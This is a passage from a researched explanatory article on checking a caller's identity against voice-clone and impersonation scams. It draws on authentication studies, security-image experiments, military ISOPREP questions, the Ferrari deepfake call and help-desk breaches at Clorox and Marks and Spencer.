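With a difference of 0.5, a user would have to look at 135 drawings, which would take nearly nine minutes at the typical speed of 3.9 seconds each. Only two of the 150 drawings produced a difference that large. With the average difference of 0.07, the formula gives about 6,900 drawings, or seven and a half hours.

### How the hidden-object login works

Castelluccia, Dürmuth and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Implicit Visual Memory-Based Authentication*, got a much larger effect from Mooney images. These are photographs reduced to patches of pure black and white, so that the object in them is hard to make out. People who have seen the original photograph recognise the object much faster. The researchers intended their scheme for fallback authentication, where a slow login matters less because people seldom need it. The version they tested works as follows:

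1. From a set of 20 Mooney images, a computer picks ten at random for the user to learn.
2. The user sees each of the ten for 3.5 seconds, then the original photograph with a one-word label for another 3.5 seconds, then the Mooney image again. After a short questionnaire, the user goes through all ten once more. This takes about five minutes in total.
3. To log in, the user looks at all 20 Mooney images in random order and either types the name of the hidden object or clicks "I don't know".
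4. The computer counts an answer as correct if it has no more than one typing error and the user started typing within 20 seconds.
5. The computer adds up a score for the 20 answers and lets the user in if the total is high enough.

The score for each answer is the natural logarithm of the probability that the real user would have given it. Suppose that 80% of people who have learned an image can name it, and 15% of those who haven't. Naming an image then scores ln 0.80, or −0.22, if it is one of the ten the user learned, and ln 0.15, or −1.90, if it isn't. Failing to name it scores ln 0.20, or −1.61, if it is one of the ten, and ln 0.85, or −0.16, if it isn't.

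For one learned and one unlearned image, the real user will most likely name only the learned one and score −0.38. An impostor who names both scores −2.12, and one who names neither scores −1.77. He can match her score only by guessing which image she learned, and he is unlikely to keep guessing right over 20 images. The computer chose the ten images she learned, so he can't guess them from her tastes, as he might if she had picked a set of faces herself.

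In the main test, 70 people tried to log in about three weeks after learning their images, and the computer wrongly refused two (2.9%). Castelluccia's team had set the passing score so that a simulated impostor who knew what every image showed would get in at most once in a thousand attempts. With the simpler scoring Denning's team used, an equally strict login would have refused 76% of the real users.

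An earlier experiment by the same team used 120 images and measured how the effect faded. Of the 360 people who started, 230 returned for a first test after one of two delays, and more than 120 took another test about eight and a half months after learning the images:

| Median delay | Named images they had learned | Named images they hadn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 72.6% | 22.6% | 50.0 points |
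| 25 days | 58.6% | 21.5% | 37.1 points |
| 264 days | 49.9% | 25.2% | 24.7 points |

The difference shrank by 13 points in the 16 days between the first two delays and by only 12 points in the next 239 days, so forgetting was again fast at first and then slow. Less than four minutes' total exposure per person still had a clear effect on memory after 264 days, though the people tested then had already taken one test, which may have refreshed their memories.

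Nobody attempted the full login after 264 days, so the 2.9% refusal rate applies only to a delay of three weeks. With half the original difference remaining, a website would have to refuse more real users, accept more impostors or show more images. Most participants were under 40 and worked in science or engineering.

### Why pictures don't suit a phone call

Ruth can't show Daniel a Mooney image over the phone, and describing the hidden object would give away the answer. She would also need a computer to store his images, mix in others and calculate his score. The test would take about three and a half minutes while he waited in a hospital corridor. She could send the images as messages, but an impostor could forward them to the real Daniel on some pretext and pass his answers back to her. Castelluccia and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use the same trick against a website.

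Ruth could instead test recognition with words, by reading out nine and asking Daniel to pick the secret one. An impostor would have a 1 in 9 chance of guessing it. With three such lists, each with its own secret word, his chance of guessing all three would be 1 in 729, about the same as his chance of guessing one word drawn at random from the list of 676.

Daniel would probably find this easier than recalling a word, but Ruth would have three words to remember. The lists could also leak the secrets. If an impostor called twice and Ruth made up new false options each time, the right word would be the only one in both versions of a list. She could prevent this by always reading out the same options, but then she would have to keep a written copy.

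Effortless learning may be more useful for secrets that people can say aloud. *Reinforcing System-Assigned Passphrases Through Implicit Learning* describes an online study of 780 participants in which about a minute of training led to an 88% login success rate a week later. That is good for an assigned secret, but a week is too short to tell whether people would remember the phrases for years.

A secret can be well learned and still be useless on the phone. Nautilus describes a computer game by Hristo Bojinov that teaches players a 30-character password through repeated movements, much as people learn to play the piano. Players don't consciously know the password, so a criminal can't force them to reveal it, but Daniel couldn't tell it to his mother either.

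### The picture that banks showed at login

By 2007, Bank of America, ING Direct and other financial companies were asking customers to choose a personal picture. After a customer typed a username, the next page showed the picture above the password box. The idea was that criminals who copied a bank's website would not know which picture to show, so the banks told customers not to type their passwords if the picture was missing.

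The customer here has the same job as Ruth. The bank has to prove its identity, and the customer has to check the proof before handing over anything valuable. Recognising a familiar picture is easy, so the main risk is that the customer doesn't check.

*The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested this on 67 customers of one bank, recruited around Harvard University. Some used their own accounts, and the others played a doctor with an invented account. They had to log in repeatedly to look up things such as the date of the last transaction. All the connections were secure, but the researchers' software made them look increasingly suspicious.

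At one login, the software removed the signs of a secure connection, "https" and the padlock. All 63 people whose behaviour the researchers could verify typed their passwords anyway. At the next login, the software replaced the picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading its "award winning" picture feature. The notice misspelled "maintenance", but 58 of 60 people typed their passwords, including 23 of the 25 who were using their own accounts. Finally, the software showed a full-page warning against continuing, and 30 of 57 people ignored it.

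One participant said he ignored the final warning because he had seen the right picture. A sign that people trust can therefore lead them to ignore other signs. Ruth could likewise overlook an unfamiliar number and an odd story because she recognizes Daniel's voice.

### Whether real customers would be more careful

Critics of the experiment argued that it exaggerated how careless people are. The participants were in a university classroom, most were students, and they had agreed to complete a list of tasks for $25. They may have trusted the researchers to keep their money safe, or felt that they had to follow instructions.

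The results partly support this criticism. Only 36% of the people using their own accounts ignored the final warning, compared with 63% of those playing a role, and the overall difference in behaviour between the two groups was statistically significant. People are evidently more careful when they have something to lose. But Schechter and colleagues point out that some participants may have guessed the study's purpose, and that customers at home may be more hurried, for example because a bill is due.

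The most cautious people may also have stayed out of the experiment. Three refused to sign the consent form because they worried about their banking data, and five said they couldn't remember their passwords or the answers to their security questions, which may have been a polite way of refusing. Even if all eight had used their own accounts and stopped at the missing picture, 23 of 33 people, or 70%, would still have typed their passwords.

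Lee and Bauer, in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, found a similar figure outside the laboratory. In 2013 they had 482 people use a realistic but fictitious bank website from their own computers. Most logged in five times over at least five days, and participants received the money that appeared in their accounts. At each login they saw an instruction not to enter their password if they didn't recognise the picture and its caption. At the last login, an "under maintenance" image replaced both, and 73% of people still typed their passwords.

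The researchers also tested whether changing the picture, the pay or the instructions would make people more careful. These are some of the 12 versions:

| Version | Typed the password without the picture |
|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 75% (30 of 40) |
| Picture nine times as large | 87% (33 of 38) |
| Blinking picture | 57% (24 of 42) |
| Picture that people had to click before logging in | 74% (29 of 39) |
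| Caption that people had to copy before logging in | 70% (30 of 43) |
| Twice the pay | 78% (35 of 45) |
| Warning about recent attacks on banks | 68% (30 of 44) |

Only the blinking picture differed significantly from the ordinary one, and that may be due to chance, since 11 comparisons have roughly a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result even when nothing has any effect. A version that combined blinking with clicking and a picture of the person's own choice did no better than the ordinary one.

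Lee, Bauer and Mazurek (2015), in *The Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, also found that 65% of people with stronger passwords logged in when the picture was missing, compared with 80% of those with weaker ones. People who are more careful about passwords may also be more careful about other parts of security, but most of those with stronger passwords still logged in without the picture.

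The fictitious bank is a weakness of this study. One participant wrote that they would never have logged in to a real account this way, though only a handful gave such explanations. Doubling the pay made no clear difference, but the sums were small compared with a family's savings.

Students did better in a university experiment by Herzberg and Margulies, where about 60% detected fake login pages that lacked their picture. Lee and Bauer note that these were computer science students who knew that attacks were coming and could earn bonus points for spotting them. Herzberg and Margulies also excluded the 26% of students in one part of the study who did not try to look for attacks. Their result is probably closest to what a family could expect in the week after a conversation about scams, when everyone is watching for them.

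Laboratory conditions may therefore explain some of the difference between 73% and 92%, but they can't explain why most people failed in both studies. Not looking is also an unlikely explanation. Of the 40 people who had the ordinary picture, 30 typed their passwords when it was missing, but only three agreed that they hadn't looked at it before typing them. Some of them probably saw the maintenance notice and believed it. Ruth could fail in the same way if she asked for the word and accepted the excuse that Daniel had hit his head.

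### Remembering to ask

Remembering to do something later, which psychologists call prospective memory, is different from remembering a fact. A man who has promised to post a letter may walk past the postbox with the letter in his pocket because nothing there reminds him, then remember it at once when his wife asks. Similarly, Ruth may know "heron" perfectly and not think of it until after she has sent the money.

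Her rehearsals with Daniel don't test this. When she quizzes him at Christmas, she has already remembered to ask, so she only tests whether he can answer. During a real scam call, she has to remember to ask for the code word while listening to a story about a car accident, and fear may make that harder.

An intention is easier to remember if something reliably brings it to mind. If Ruth plans to ask for the code word whenever a call seems suspicious, she will remember only if she becomes suspicious, and a good clone gives her little reason to be. The bank customers had more help. A missing picture left a gap on the page, and in the online study a message reminded them to look for the picture. If nobody mentions the code word during a phone call, Ruth will not see or hear that anything is missing.

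### Why rare attacks are easy to miss

People are also worse at noticing things that seldom happen. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, had participants handle 300 emails in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy followed a logarithmic curve, falling by about the same amount with each halving of the attack rate. This implies that a good spam filter makes the attacks that get past it more dangerous, because people rarely see any.

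Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019) reports that the experiment had only 33 participants, all students. A participant in the 1% group would have seen only three attacks, so the success rate for that group is based on few cases. But psychologists had already found the same effect in other tasks, which makes the result more believable.

A larger experiment, reported in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, seems to conflict with this result, but it gives little evidence about how well people detect a single fake among hundreds of ordinary calls. The 1,006 participants judged whether 20 political speeches were fabricated, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly whether four or 16 were fake. Even four fakes in 20 is a rate of 20%, the highest that Sawyer and Hancock tried, and the participants knew they were looking for fakes.

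In most listening tests, a far higher share of the speech is fake than in everyday life. In *Warning*, a study of whether people can detect fake speech, half the clips were fake. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) argues that such laboratory conditions lead researchers to overestimate how well people can detect artificial speech.

Suppose Daniel calls his mother twice a week. Over three years she will get about 310 calls in his voice. If one of them is fake, the rate of fakes is 0.3%, about a third of the lowest rate in the email experiment. She can't stay alert through all those calls, and it would be unreasonable to ask for the code word every time he calls to chat.

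She could instead ask only when a caller wants money or confidential information. If the real Daniel asks for money four times in those three years and an impostor does so once, one request in five is fake, so the attack is no longer rare among the calls Ruth has to check. A request for money is also easier to notice than a feeling of suspicion, and the impostor can't avoid making it, because he wants money.

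This is an inference from emails and login pages, and phone calls may differ. For the rule to work, Ruth has to ask even when she is certain she is talking to her son, because a good clone will make her just as certain. The four real requests then let her practice asking and Daniel practice answering. She should explain the rule to him beforehand so that he doesn't take the question as an insult.

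## Questions only the real person could answer: a downed pilot and a Ferrari executive

When Ruth does ask, she could ask about something she and Daniel both already remember instead of a code word, so neither has to learn anything new. The American military identifies missing pilots this way, using facts the pilots recorded before they flew. In 2024 a Ferrari executive did it with a question he made up during the call.

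### The isolated personnel report

Rescuers who hear a missing pilot's voice on the radio face the same problem as Ruth, with more lives at stake. The enemy may have captured the radio and be using it to lure a helicopter into gun range. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-50, Personnel Recovery* (2015) therefore treats confirming a person's identity as part of finding them.

People who might be cut off from their own side fill in an isolated personnel report, or ISOPREP, beforehand. Most of the form covers ordinary details such as blood type and boot size, but the last part is for authentication. Under the Department of Defense's *DD Form 1833 Test (V2) (Instructions)* (2008), they provide four statements about their lives and a four-digit number.

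Each statement should record a strong memory of a real event or detail that can't change. The department's example describes a black and tan Doberman named Crockett, whose owner lived in Porter, Oklahoma, in 1972. Rescuers must be able to draw at least four questions from each statement, and here they can ask for the state, the town, the dog's name and its colour. Four statements therefore provide at least 16 questions. An enemy who overhears one answer can't use it if the rescuers ask a different question next time.

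The instructions rule out favourites and current pets because these change, and invented stories because a person in pain or under stress may not remember them. Google's users had both problems with their secret questions.

The Center for Civil-Military Relations' *CCMR ISOPREP Instructions* (2017), for staff and contractors who travel abroad, adds that the details must not be public. A person could use where they met their spouse, but not where they married, which is public record. In one of its sample statements, a man meets his future wife in a university cafeteria by tripping and spilling chocolate milk on her white dress. Other samples are about a first car and a first pet, which are weaker choices because websites have long used them as secret questions and many people have posted about them.

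Rescuers check the four-digit number by asking for the sum, difference or product of some of its digits. If the number is 8142, they might ask for the first digit plus the last. The answer is ten. An eavesdropper learns only that those two digits add up to ten, which leaves eight possible pairs if the digits must differ. An impostor who knows the rules but not the number has at best a 1 in 9 chance of guessing a sum and a 1 in 18 chance of guessing a product. The department forbids zeros, which would make any product that includes them zero.

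Ruth and Daniel could copy this trick, but Daniel would have to remember an arbitrary number, which is as easy to forget as any other unused code. The statements on the form suit a family better than the number.

The completed form is confidential. According to the National Defense University's *PRMS ISOPREP*, a unit's intelligence or operations staff usually keep it, and rescuers can look it up in a database. At the Center for Civil-Military Relations, people must read their statements out over a non-hotel landline and may not email them. A timetable from the Naval Postgraduate School requires renewal every six or twelve months, depending on the region.

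Renewing the record keeps it current, but people who only reread what they wrote get little practice recalling it. They shouldn't need much, since they would remember the dog or the chocolate milk without the form. The written record is for the rescuers, who may never have met the person on the radio.

### Scott O'Grady and Roger Locher

On 2 June 1995, a Bosnian Serb missile hit Captain Scott O'Grady's F-16. O'Grady ejected and hid in the woods for six days. Early on 8 June, another American pilot, Captain Thomas Hanford, was calling O'Grady's call sign over Bosnia when he heard a reply. Hanford described the contact to reporters the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It’s the 4th of July in June for Pilot*.

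A fellow pilot's letter in the 80th FS Headhunters' *Les Bell* (2011) recounts the questions. Hanford didn't have all the information from O'Grady's report, so he asked which squadron O'Grady had belonged to at Kunsan, an air base in South Korea. O'Grady answered with its nickname, "Juvats", three times. When the rescue helicopters arrived, their crews asked what people had called him in high school when he was drunk. He passed that test too, and they picked him up.

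Bell listened to the helicopters on his own radio, so he is a good witness to the high-school question. But he was not yet in the air when Hanford made contact, and he introduces that exchange with "something like this". The copy of the letter in Florida International University's *O'Grady* is dated the day of the rescue, so there was little time to embellish the story. But the Los Angeles Times does not mention either question. Neither does *Eagle County Civil Air Patrol Cadet Squadron hears three sides*, Peck's account of a talk that O'Grady and Hanford gave 24 years later. In Peck's version, O'Grady identified himself to the Marines by wearing a bright orange hat.

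It is also unclear whether the helicopter crews took their question from O'Grady's file. A diary blog, Herky Life's *Scott O’Grady* (1995), calls the check an "ISOPREP identification", but the diarist doesn't seem to have been there. A drunken nickname would break the 2008 rule against embarrassing details.

Hanford's question was not very hard. A base has only a few squadrons, so someone who knew where O'Grady had served could have guessed the answer. But according to the Los Angeles Times, only his fellow pilots knew O'Grady's name, and on the radio he was "Basher Five Two". An impostor would have had to identify him before looking up his career.

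Roger Locher spent 23 days evading capture in North Vietnam in 1972. In *Rescue of Roger Locher, Oyster 1 Bravo*, Fred Hastings recalls that crew members had to keep three questions on file. After so long, the rescuers feared that the enemy might have learned Locher's answers, so they asked people at his base for another question. A fellow graduate of Kansas State University suggested asking about a bar that students used to visit.

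The rescuers asked Locher, "What are Kites?" He replied that it was where you drink beer. The question was particularly good because it seems to have an obvious answer. An impostor with excellent English would probably have described a toy on a string and given himself away without noticing.

Both men were exhausted and in danger, unlike the laboratory participants, and still answered at once. But two successes don't establish a success rate, and veterans are more likely to retell a rescue that worked than one in which the pilot couldn't answer.

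### Proof of life

Hostage negotiators often can't speak to the hostage, but they can give the kidnappers a question that only the hostage should be able to answer, usually one the family has suggested. The right answer shows that the hostage was alive to hear the question and that these kidnappers can reach him. A photograph is weaker evidence because it may be old or, as the FBI has warned, doctored.

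Negotiators need a new question each time because the kidnappers hear every answer, so statements with several details are useful. The Center for Civil-Military Relations tells its staff that their reports are used to confirm their identity if they are kidnapped.

A proof-of-life question should also expose a criminal who has no hostage, like the man who told Deborah Del Mastro that a cartel was holding her daughter. But he had ordered her not to speak, so she would have had to disobey him to ask one.

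The negotiator gets the answer through somebody else, so it can't prove who is speaking. Ruth has the same problem when she questions a caller. An impostor who has taken over a cousin's WhatsApp account could keep her talking while he messages the real Daniel, "What was the name of that awful campsite?" If Daniel replies quickly, the impostor has the answer. A captured pilot may also answer correctly at gunpoint. A correct answer shows that it came from someone who remembers, but Ruth still has to judge whether that person is the one on the line and is speaking freely.

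### The Ferrari call

On a Tuesday morning in July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from Benedetto Vigna, the company's chief executive. The sender mentioned a big acquisition, told him to be ready to sign a non-disclosure agreement and asked for "utmost discretion" (Lepido, 2024, *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*). The messages came from an unfamiliar number, and the profile picture wasn't Vigna's usual one.

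The executive then received a phone call from someone with Vigna's southern Italian accent, who said he was using a different phone because he had to discuss something confidential. The caller said the deal could run into problems connected with China and would require a currency hedge. The executive began to notice slightly mechanical intonations. He apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked for the title of the book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. The book was *Decalogue of Complexity* by Alberto Felice De Toni.

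The messages are the best-documented part of the story because Bloomberg, which broke it, saw them. Everything about the call, including the accent, the question and the sudden end, comes from unnamed people familiar with the episode. Ferrari declined to comment, and Lepido doesn't name the executive or mention any technical analysis of the voice. The AI Incident Database gives the date as 16 July but marks it as approximate.

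If the account is right, the question worked partly because the impostor gave up. He could have said that he recommended a dozen books a month and was too busy for such questions. The real Vigna might have said the same, and the executive would have needed another way to decide whether the caller was genuine.

The executive also asked only after he became suspicious. He might never have asked if a better clone had called from a less suspicious number. He would have been safer with a rule that any request for an unusual transaction requires a check, like the one suggested for Ruth.

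### Old memories and recent events

The pilots' questions relied on memories that were years old, while the Ferrari question relied on one that was a few days old:

| Question | When someone chose it | Age of the memory | Who else might have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Grady's squadron at Kunsan | During the radio contact | From an earlier posting | People who had served with him |
| O'Grady's nickname when drunk | Unclear | About ten years | School friends |
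| What Kites were | Shortly before the rescue | From his student days | Other Kansas State students |
| The book Vigna had recommended | During the call | A few days | Anyone who saw or heard the recommendation |

The activation formula from the password experiment helps explain why both kinds of fact are easier to remember than an unused code word. In the earlier example, a word that went unused for two years had a sum of 0.037. With the same decay parameter, a single event four days ago has a sum of 0.5. If Daniel called the family dog by name once a day for ten years, and the dog died twelve years ago, the sum is about 47.

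With the same noise value as before, the odds of recalling the four-day-old event are about 560 times the odds of recalling the unused word. The exact figure means little, because Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to passwords. But the order is plausible, since the dog's name has been repeated thousands of times and the recent event has had little time to fade.

The two kinds of fact are also hard to steal for different reasons. A filed fact is safe only while nobody has published it and the file stays secret. The book recommendation was in no file, and nobody could have known it would become a password until the executive asked about it. An impostor can't prepare for such a question unless he happens to have a record of the event.

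Locher's rescuers combined the advantages of both by asking a new question about an old memory. Ruth can do the same. If she and Daniel once got locked out of a holiday cottage and climbed in through the laundry window, she can ask him how they got in. He will probably remember it years later, and she doesn't need to have told anyone it was a secret.

### Tests of questions about recent activity

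Researchers have tried to automatically generate new security questions for people who have lost a password. These "dynamic security questions" are about the calls, messages and locations a phone already records, so its owner has nothing to set up, and the answers change every day.

*GeoSQ Geographical Security Questions for Fallback Authentication* (2019) summarises a small 2015 study by Hang and colleagues. Of the seven kinds of question they considered, those about text messages and recently used apps seemed the easiest to remember. But 19 people who played attackers were very successful at guessing the answers about texts, and less successful with apps, at 35%.

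Albayram and Khan (2016) ran a longer test, reported in *Evaluating smartphone-based dynamic security questions for fallback authentication*. Over 30 days, 24 undergraduates answered questions about the previous 24 hours. They had signed up in pairs of close friends or partners, and each also tried to answer the questions meant for their partner and for a stranger. The questions about calls, texts and places required recall, for example of who had phoned at a given time. The results for these three were:

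| Subject of the question | Real user | Close friend or partner | Stranger | Real user compared with friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 76% | 13% | 0.8% | 6 to 1 |
| Text message | 46% | 8% | 0.2% | 6 to 1 |
| Location | 69% | 29% | 3.8% | 2.4 to 1 |

Strangers almost never guessed correctly, but friends often knew where the person had been. The low figure for friends on text messages seems to conflict with Hang's result. The wording of the questions may explain the difference, since a friend can more easily guess whom someone texts a lot than who sent a message at 4:20 on Friday afternoon.

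People failed about a quarter of the questions about their own recent phone calls and more than half of those about texts. They sent and received an average of 69 texts a day, so individual messages were easy to confuse. The time of day is also a poor reminder, because few people think of a conversation as the one at 11:25. A book recommendation is easier to remember because it has a subject the recipient can describe.

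Asking several questions works much better than asking one. Suppose Ruth asks three questions as hard as the ones about calls and accepts two right answers. If the answers are independent, the real Daniel passes 85% of the time, a close friend about 5% and a stranger about once in 5,000 attempts. Daniel can forget one answer and still pass, and the caller never gets to choose an easier question. In practice the answers aren't fully independent, because an impostor who has the call records knows all three.

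The participants were all between 18 and 23, and they answered on a phone that suggested names as they typed. Older people who must answer aloud might do worse. But Ruth can choose a memorable event, while software can only guess which events are memorable by looking for unusual entries in a log.

### How a fresh question can fail

The real person may have forgotten the event, or may never have thought it worth remembering. Vigna might recommend many books, and the executive who received one recommendation would remember it better than Vigna would. Ruth should ask about something that mattered to Daniel too. If he can't answer, she can ask about something else, but she has to choose the subject herself and stop after three questions. Otherwise an impostor can keep saying "I don't remember that, try another" until she asks about something he has looked up.

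An attacker who has read the family's messages may know recent events better than the family does. If Vigna had recommended the book by email, anyone with access to his mailbox could have found the title while the executive waited. The safest questions are about things people said or did face to face and never wrote about or photographed. Such questions are easier to find for colleagues who share an office than for relatives who live far apart. Most of what Ruth and Daniel have told each other lately may be in their messages, so they will do better with memories from the years when they lived together.

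Ruth can also give the answer away. "Did you finish that book about complexity?" invites a caller to say yes. Even a neutral question with two possible answers is weak, because an impostor will guess right half the time, so a correct answer at most doubles the odds that the caller is genuine. Vague questions are also risky. If she asks what they talked about on Sunday and he says "Work, mostly, and how you've been", she may fill in the rest from memory and feel reassured. She should settle on one specific answer before she asks.

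This is a lot to think about for someone who believes her son is in hospital. Asking "What's our word?" is easier than inventing a good fresh question. The military spares its rescuers this work by preparing statements in advance. Ruth could likewise write down three questions and keep them by the phone, leaving out the answers in case a burglar finds the list. She should avoid questions that other relatives could answer in a group chat, and replace any she has used on a suspicious call.

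### Shared memories as keys

Some developers want software to manage such questions. *Deepfakes With Shared Secrets*, a programme entry from the Danish hacker camp BornHack, describes a "Doppelgänger Protocol" that turns shared memories into authentication keys. Two people write memory questions together, and their browsers generate a pair of cryptographic keys for each of them. They can then verify each other through challenges that only the right person should be able to answer. The OpenSSL Conference's schedule for October 2026 lists a talk by Bateman (2026), founder of the company realxreal.ai, on using shared secrets against deepfakes.

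Neither description includes a test of whether people can still answer months or years later. Turning a memory into a key also brings back problems that a human asker avoids. A key normally depends on an exact input, so software may reject a right answer worded slightly differently, as websites did with secret questions. A key derived only from the answer is also no harder to guess than the answer itself. A question with a thousand plausible answers is fairly safe on the phone, but a computer that can check its guesses can try them all almost instantly.

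A protocol can avoid this by generating random keys and storing them on the two devices. But then the proof depends mainly on having the right phone, and Daniel may be calling from a borrowed one.

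## Help desks: when the exception for forgotten secrets lets impostors in

Any check that relies on a phone or a memorized secret needs an exception for people who lose the phone or forget the secret. Large companies use theirs every day, when employees who have forgotten a password or broken a phone call a help desk and an agent decides whether to let them back in. The agent has the same job as Ruth, but has probably never heard the employee's voice before and will soon take another call like it.

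An impostor can use the fallback too, by saying he has forgotten. If a is his chance of passing the main check and b is his chance of passing the fallback, his overall chance is

a + (1 − a) × b

Suppose Ruth and Daniel have a random code word, which Daniel has a 60% chance of remembering and an impostor has a 1 in 676 chance of guessing. Daniel is then about 400 times as likely as an impostor to give the right word. Suppose Ruth also lets anyone who misses the word answer an easier question, which Daniel would get right 80% of the time and an impostor 15% of the time. Daniel now gets through 92% of the time and an impostor about 15%, so Daniel is only about 6 times as likely to get through. Almost all of the impostor's chance comes from the easier question, so a longer code word would barely reduce it.

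### The calls to Clorox's help desk

In August 2023 hackers attacked Clorox, the American maker of bleach and other cleaning products. Two years later Clorox sued Cognizant, the IT company that had run its help desk since 2013. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) attributes the attack to a criminal group called Scattered Spider. According to Clorox's complaint, a caller asked for passwords and Cognizant's agents provided them, so the group needed no "elaborate ploy".

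The Record, a cybersecurity news site, summarizes the complaint's account of the calls. The caller claimed to be an employee without a password. The agent asked him to connect to Clorox's private network, and he said he had no password for that either. The agent agreed to reset both. The caller then said that his second factor, the extra proof of identity required after a password, wasn't working. The agent reset that too, though Clorox thinks the request should have made the agent suspicious. The caller rang again the same day and got the second factor reset a second time, then made a third call to ask for a reset of a different login.

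The lawsuit includes partial transcripts of three conversations. According to Carrier Management (2025), they allegedly show agents complying without asking for an employee number or a manager's name. TechInformed reports further allegations that the help desk also reset the login of someone on Clorox's IT security team, which gave the attacker wider access, and that it told neither the employee nor the manager about the resets afterward. A message to the employee would have given him a chance to say he hadn't called.

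If the complaint is accurate, the main failure was that nobody asked the caller to prove their identity. The reports don't mention voice cloning, which would have helped the caller little if the agents didn't know the employee's voice.

Clorox claims $380 million in damages. About $50 million of that is for repairs, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), and the rest is for products it couldn't ship. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed. In a statement to Cyber Daily, it also called Clorox's own security system "inept". Each company could be partly right, because a reset password can let an intruder in, but how far the intruder gets depends largely on internal defences.

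In March 2026, a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation against Cognizant but let most of the lawsuit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The companies' contract limited damages except in cases of gross negligence. According to the law firm Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, the court treated the handling of passwords and second factors as a critical security function, so careless resets could fall under that exception. The ruling concerned whether Clorox's allegations, if true, would support its claims, so it doesn't establish what happened on the calls.

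### The attack on Marks and Spencer

The British retailer Marks and Spencer suffered a similar attack in April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that the attackers got in through "sophisticated impersonation", according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He said they had posed as a particular person and had that person's details, which took more preparation than just asking for a new password. He also said that a third party was involved, but in that answer he didn't name the third party or mention a help desk, so the attack may have been less like the one on Clorox than it appears.

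The company estimated that the attack would cost it £300 million in profit, before insurance and other recoveries.

Clorox's complaint implies that a few routine questions would have stopped the caller. But questions about an employee number or a manager's name might not stop attackers who already have the person's details. Many colleagues also know these facts, just as many friends know the name of Daniel's first dog.

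A large company also gives an impostor many chances. Norman said that 50,000 people, including contractors, work on the company's systems, and that an attacker may need to be lucky with only one of them. If a help desk refuses 99% of impostors' calls and its agents judge each call afresh, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred calls will succeed (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Ruth would remember a suspicious call from the day before, but an agent won't know about a colleague's suspicious call unless the help desk keeps a shared record of failed attempts.

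### Why a claim to have forgotten works

Real employees and impostors both say they have forgotten their passwords, so the claim barely helps the agent tell them apart. But the agent knows that nearly everyone who says it is telling the truth.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent handles 20 resets a day, or 5,000 a year, and that one of those 5,000 callers is an impostor. The agent has good instincts and suspects 80% of impostors but only 2% of real employees. In a year, the agent will suspect about 100 real employees and, on average, 0.8 impostors. More than 99% of the suspicions will be wrong, so an agent who learns from experience will learn to ignore them. Participants in Sawyer and Hancock's email experiment were also worse at catching attacks when attacks were rare.

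Agents also face quicker consequences for turning away an employee than for letting in an impostor. An employee who can't get back to work complains at once, perhaps to the agent's boss, but an intrusion can go unnoticed for days. Marks and Spencer took two days to discover its intruders, who didn't contact the company for about a week. By then, an agent at a busy help desk would have handled a hundred other calls and might not remember the impostor's.

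Pressure to work fast makes this worse. If an employer judges agents by how quickly they finish calls, every extra question counts against them a little, but protects the company perhaps once a year. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the current American standard on proving identity online, calls the replacement of lost credentials "the weak point in many authentication mechanisms" and notes that costs such as running call centres lead organisations to use cheap and often less secure methods. It also warns that attackers can manipulate the people who help with recovery. All this would explain the calls that Clorox describes, though it doesn't prove why those agents acted as they did.

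Ruth could acquire the same habit if Daniel forgets "heron" every Christmas, which is another reason to rehearse until he reliably remembers it.

### What websites do when people lose everything

Impostors can make the same claim to a website. Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *We've Disabled MFA for You*, studied what happens when users lose an account's second factor, such as the phone that produces their login codes. They first read the help pages of 1,303 websites that offered a second factor. About 38% told locked-out users to contact support, and 35% offered backup codes, which users save in advance and enter if they lose the phone. A quarter published no explanation of what to do. Only 16 websites mentioned security questions.

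The researchers then opened accounts on 71 of the websites and waited a week before trying to get back in without the second factor. Where they had to ask for help, they said they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet. They also acted as if they had lost any backup codes. These were the results:

| Outcome | Websites |
|---|---|
| Let the researchers back in | 37 |
| Asked for identity documents or other sensitive proof, which the researchers declined to give | 13 |
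| Insisted on the original second factor or the backup method | 10 |
| Offered no usable way to ask for help | 6 |
| Kept them out for another reason | 1 |
| Had not answered | 4 |

For 26 of the 37 recovered accounts, access to the email inbox was enough. At those websites, passing the fallback did not distinguish the owner from a thief who had taken over the inbox. Four websites restored access immediately without asking any questions. Others asked when the researchers had opened the account or where they usually logged in from, and much of that information was public or in the inbox.

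Backup codes are the closest thing here to a forgotten code word. The researchers had the codes for 39 accounts and got into 22 without using them. Sixteen websites kept the researchers out, and one didn't reply. Only six of the 39 websites had tried to make sure during setup that the user had saved the codes.

Websites were also inconsistent in how they treated the almost unused account. Some let the researchers back in because they thought it would do no harm, while others refused because the researchers could open a new one.

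The accounts were new, free and nearly empty, and websites may be stricter when there is money to steal. The 71 websites also weren't a random sample, since the researchers picked 16 of them by hand and left out sites that required data such as credit card or identity card details. But Amft and colleagues cite a similar study by Gerlitz and others, who also recovered about half of their accounts.

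### The American standard on account recovery

NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes its guidelines for American government services, but they influence other organisations too. The fourth revision of the relevant volume, SP 800-63B, appeared in July 2025. It recognises four general ways of recovering an account:

- **A saved recovery code.** The user gets a long random code in advance and keeps it offline, for example on paper. It works once.
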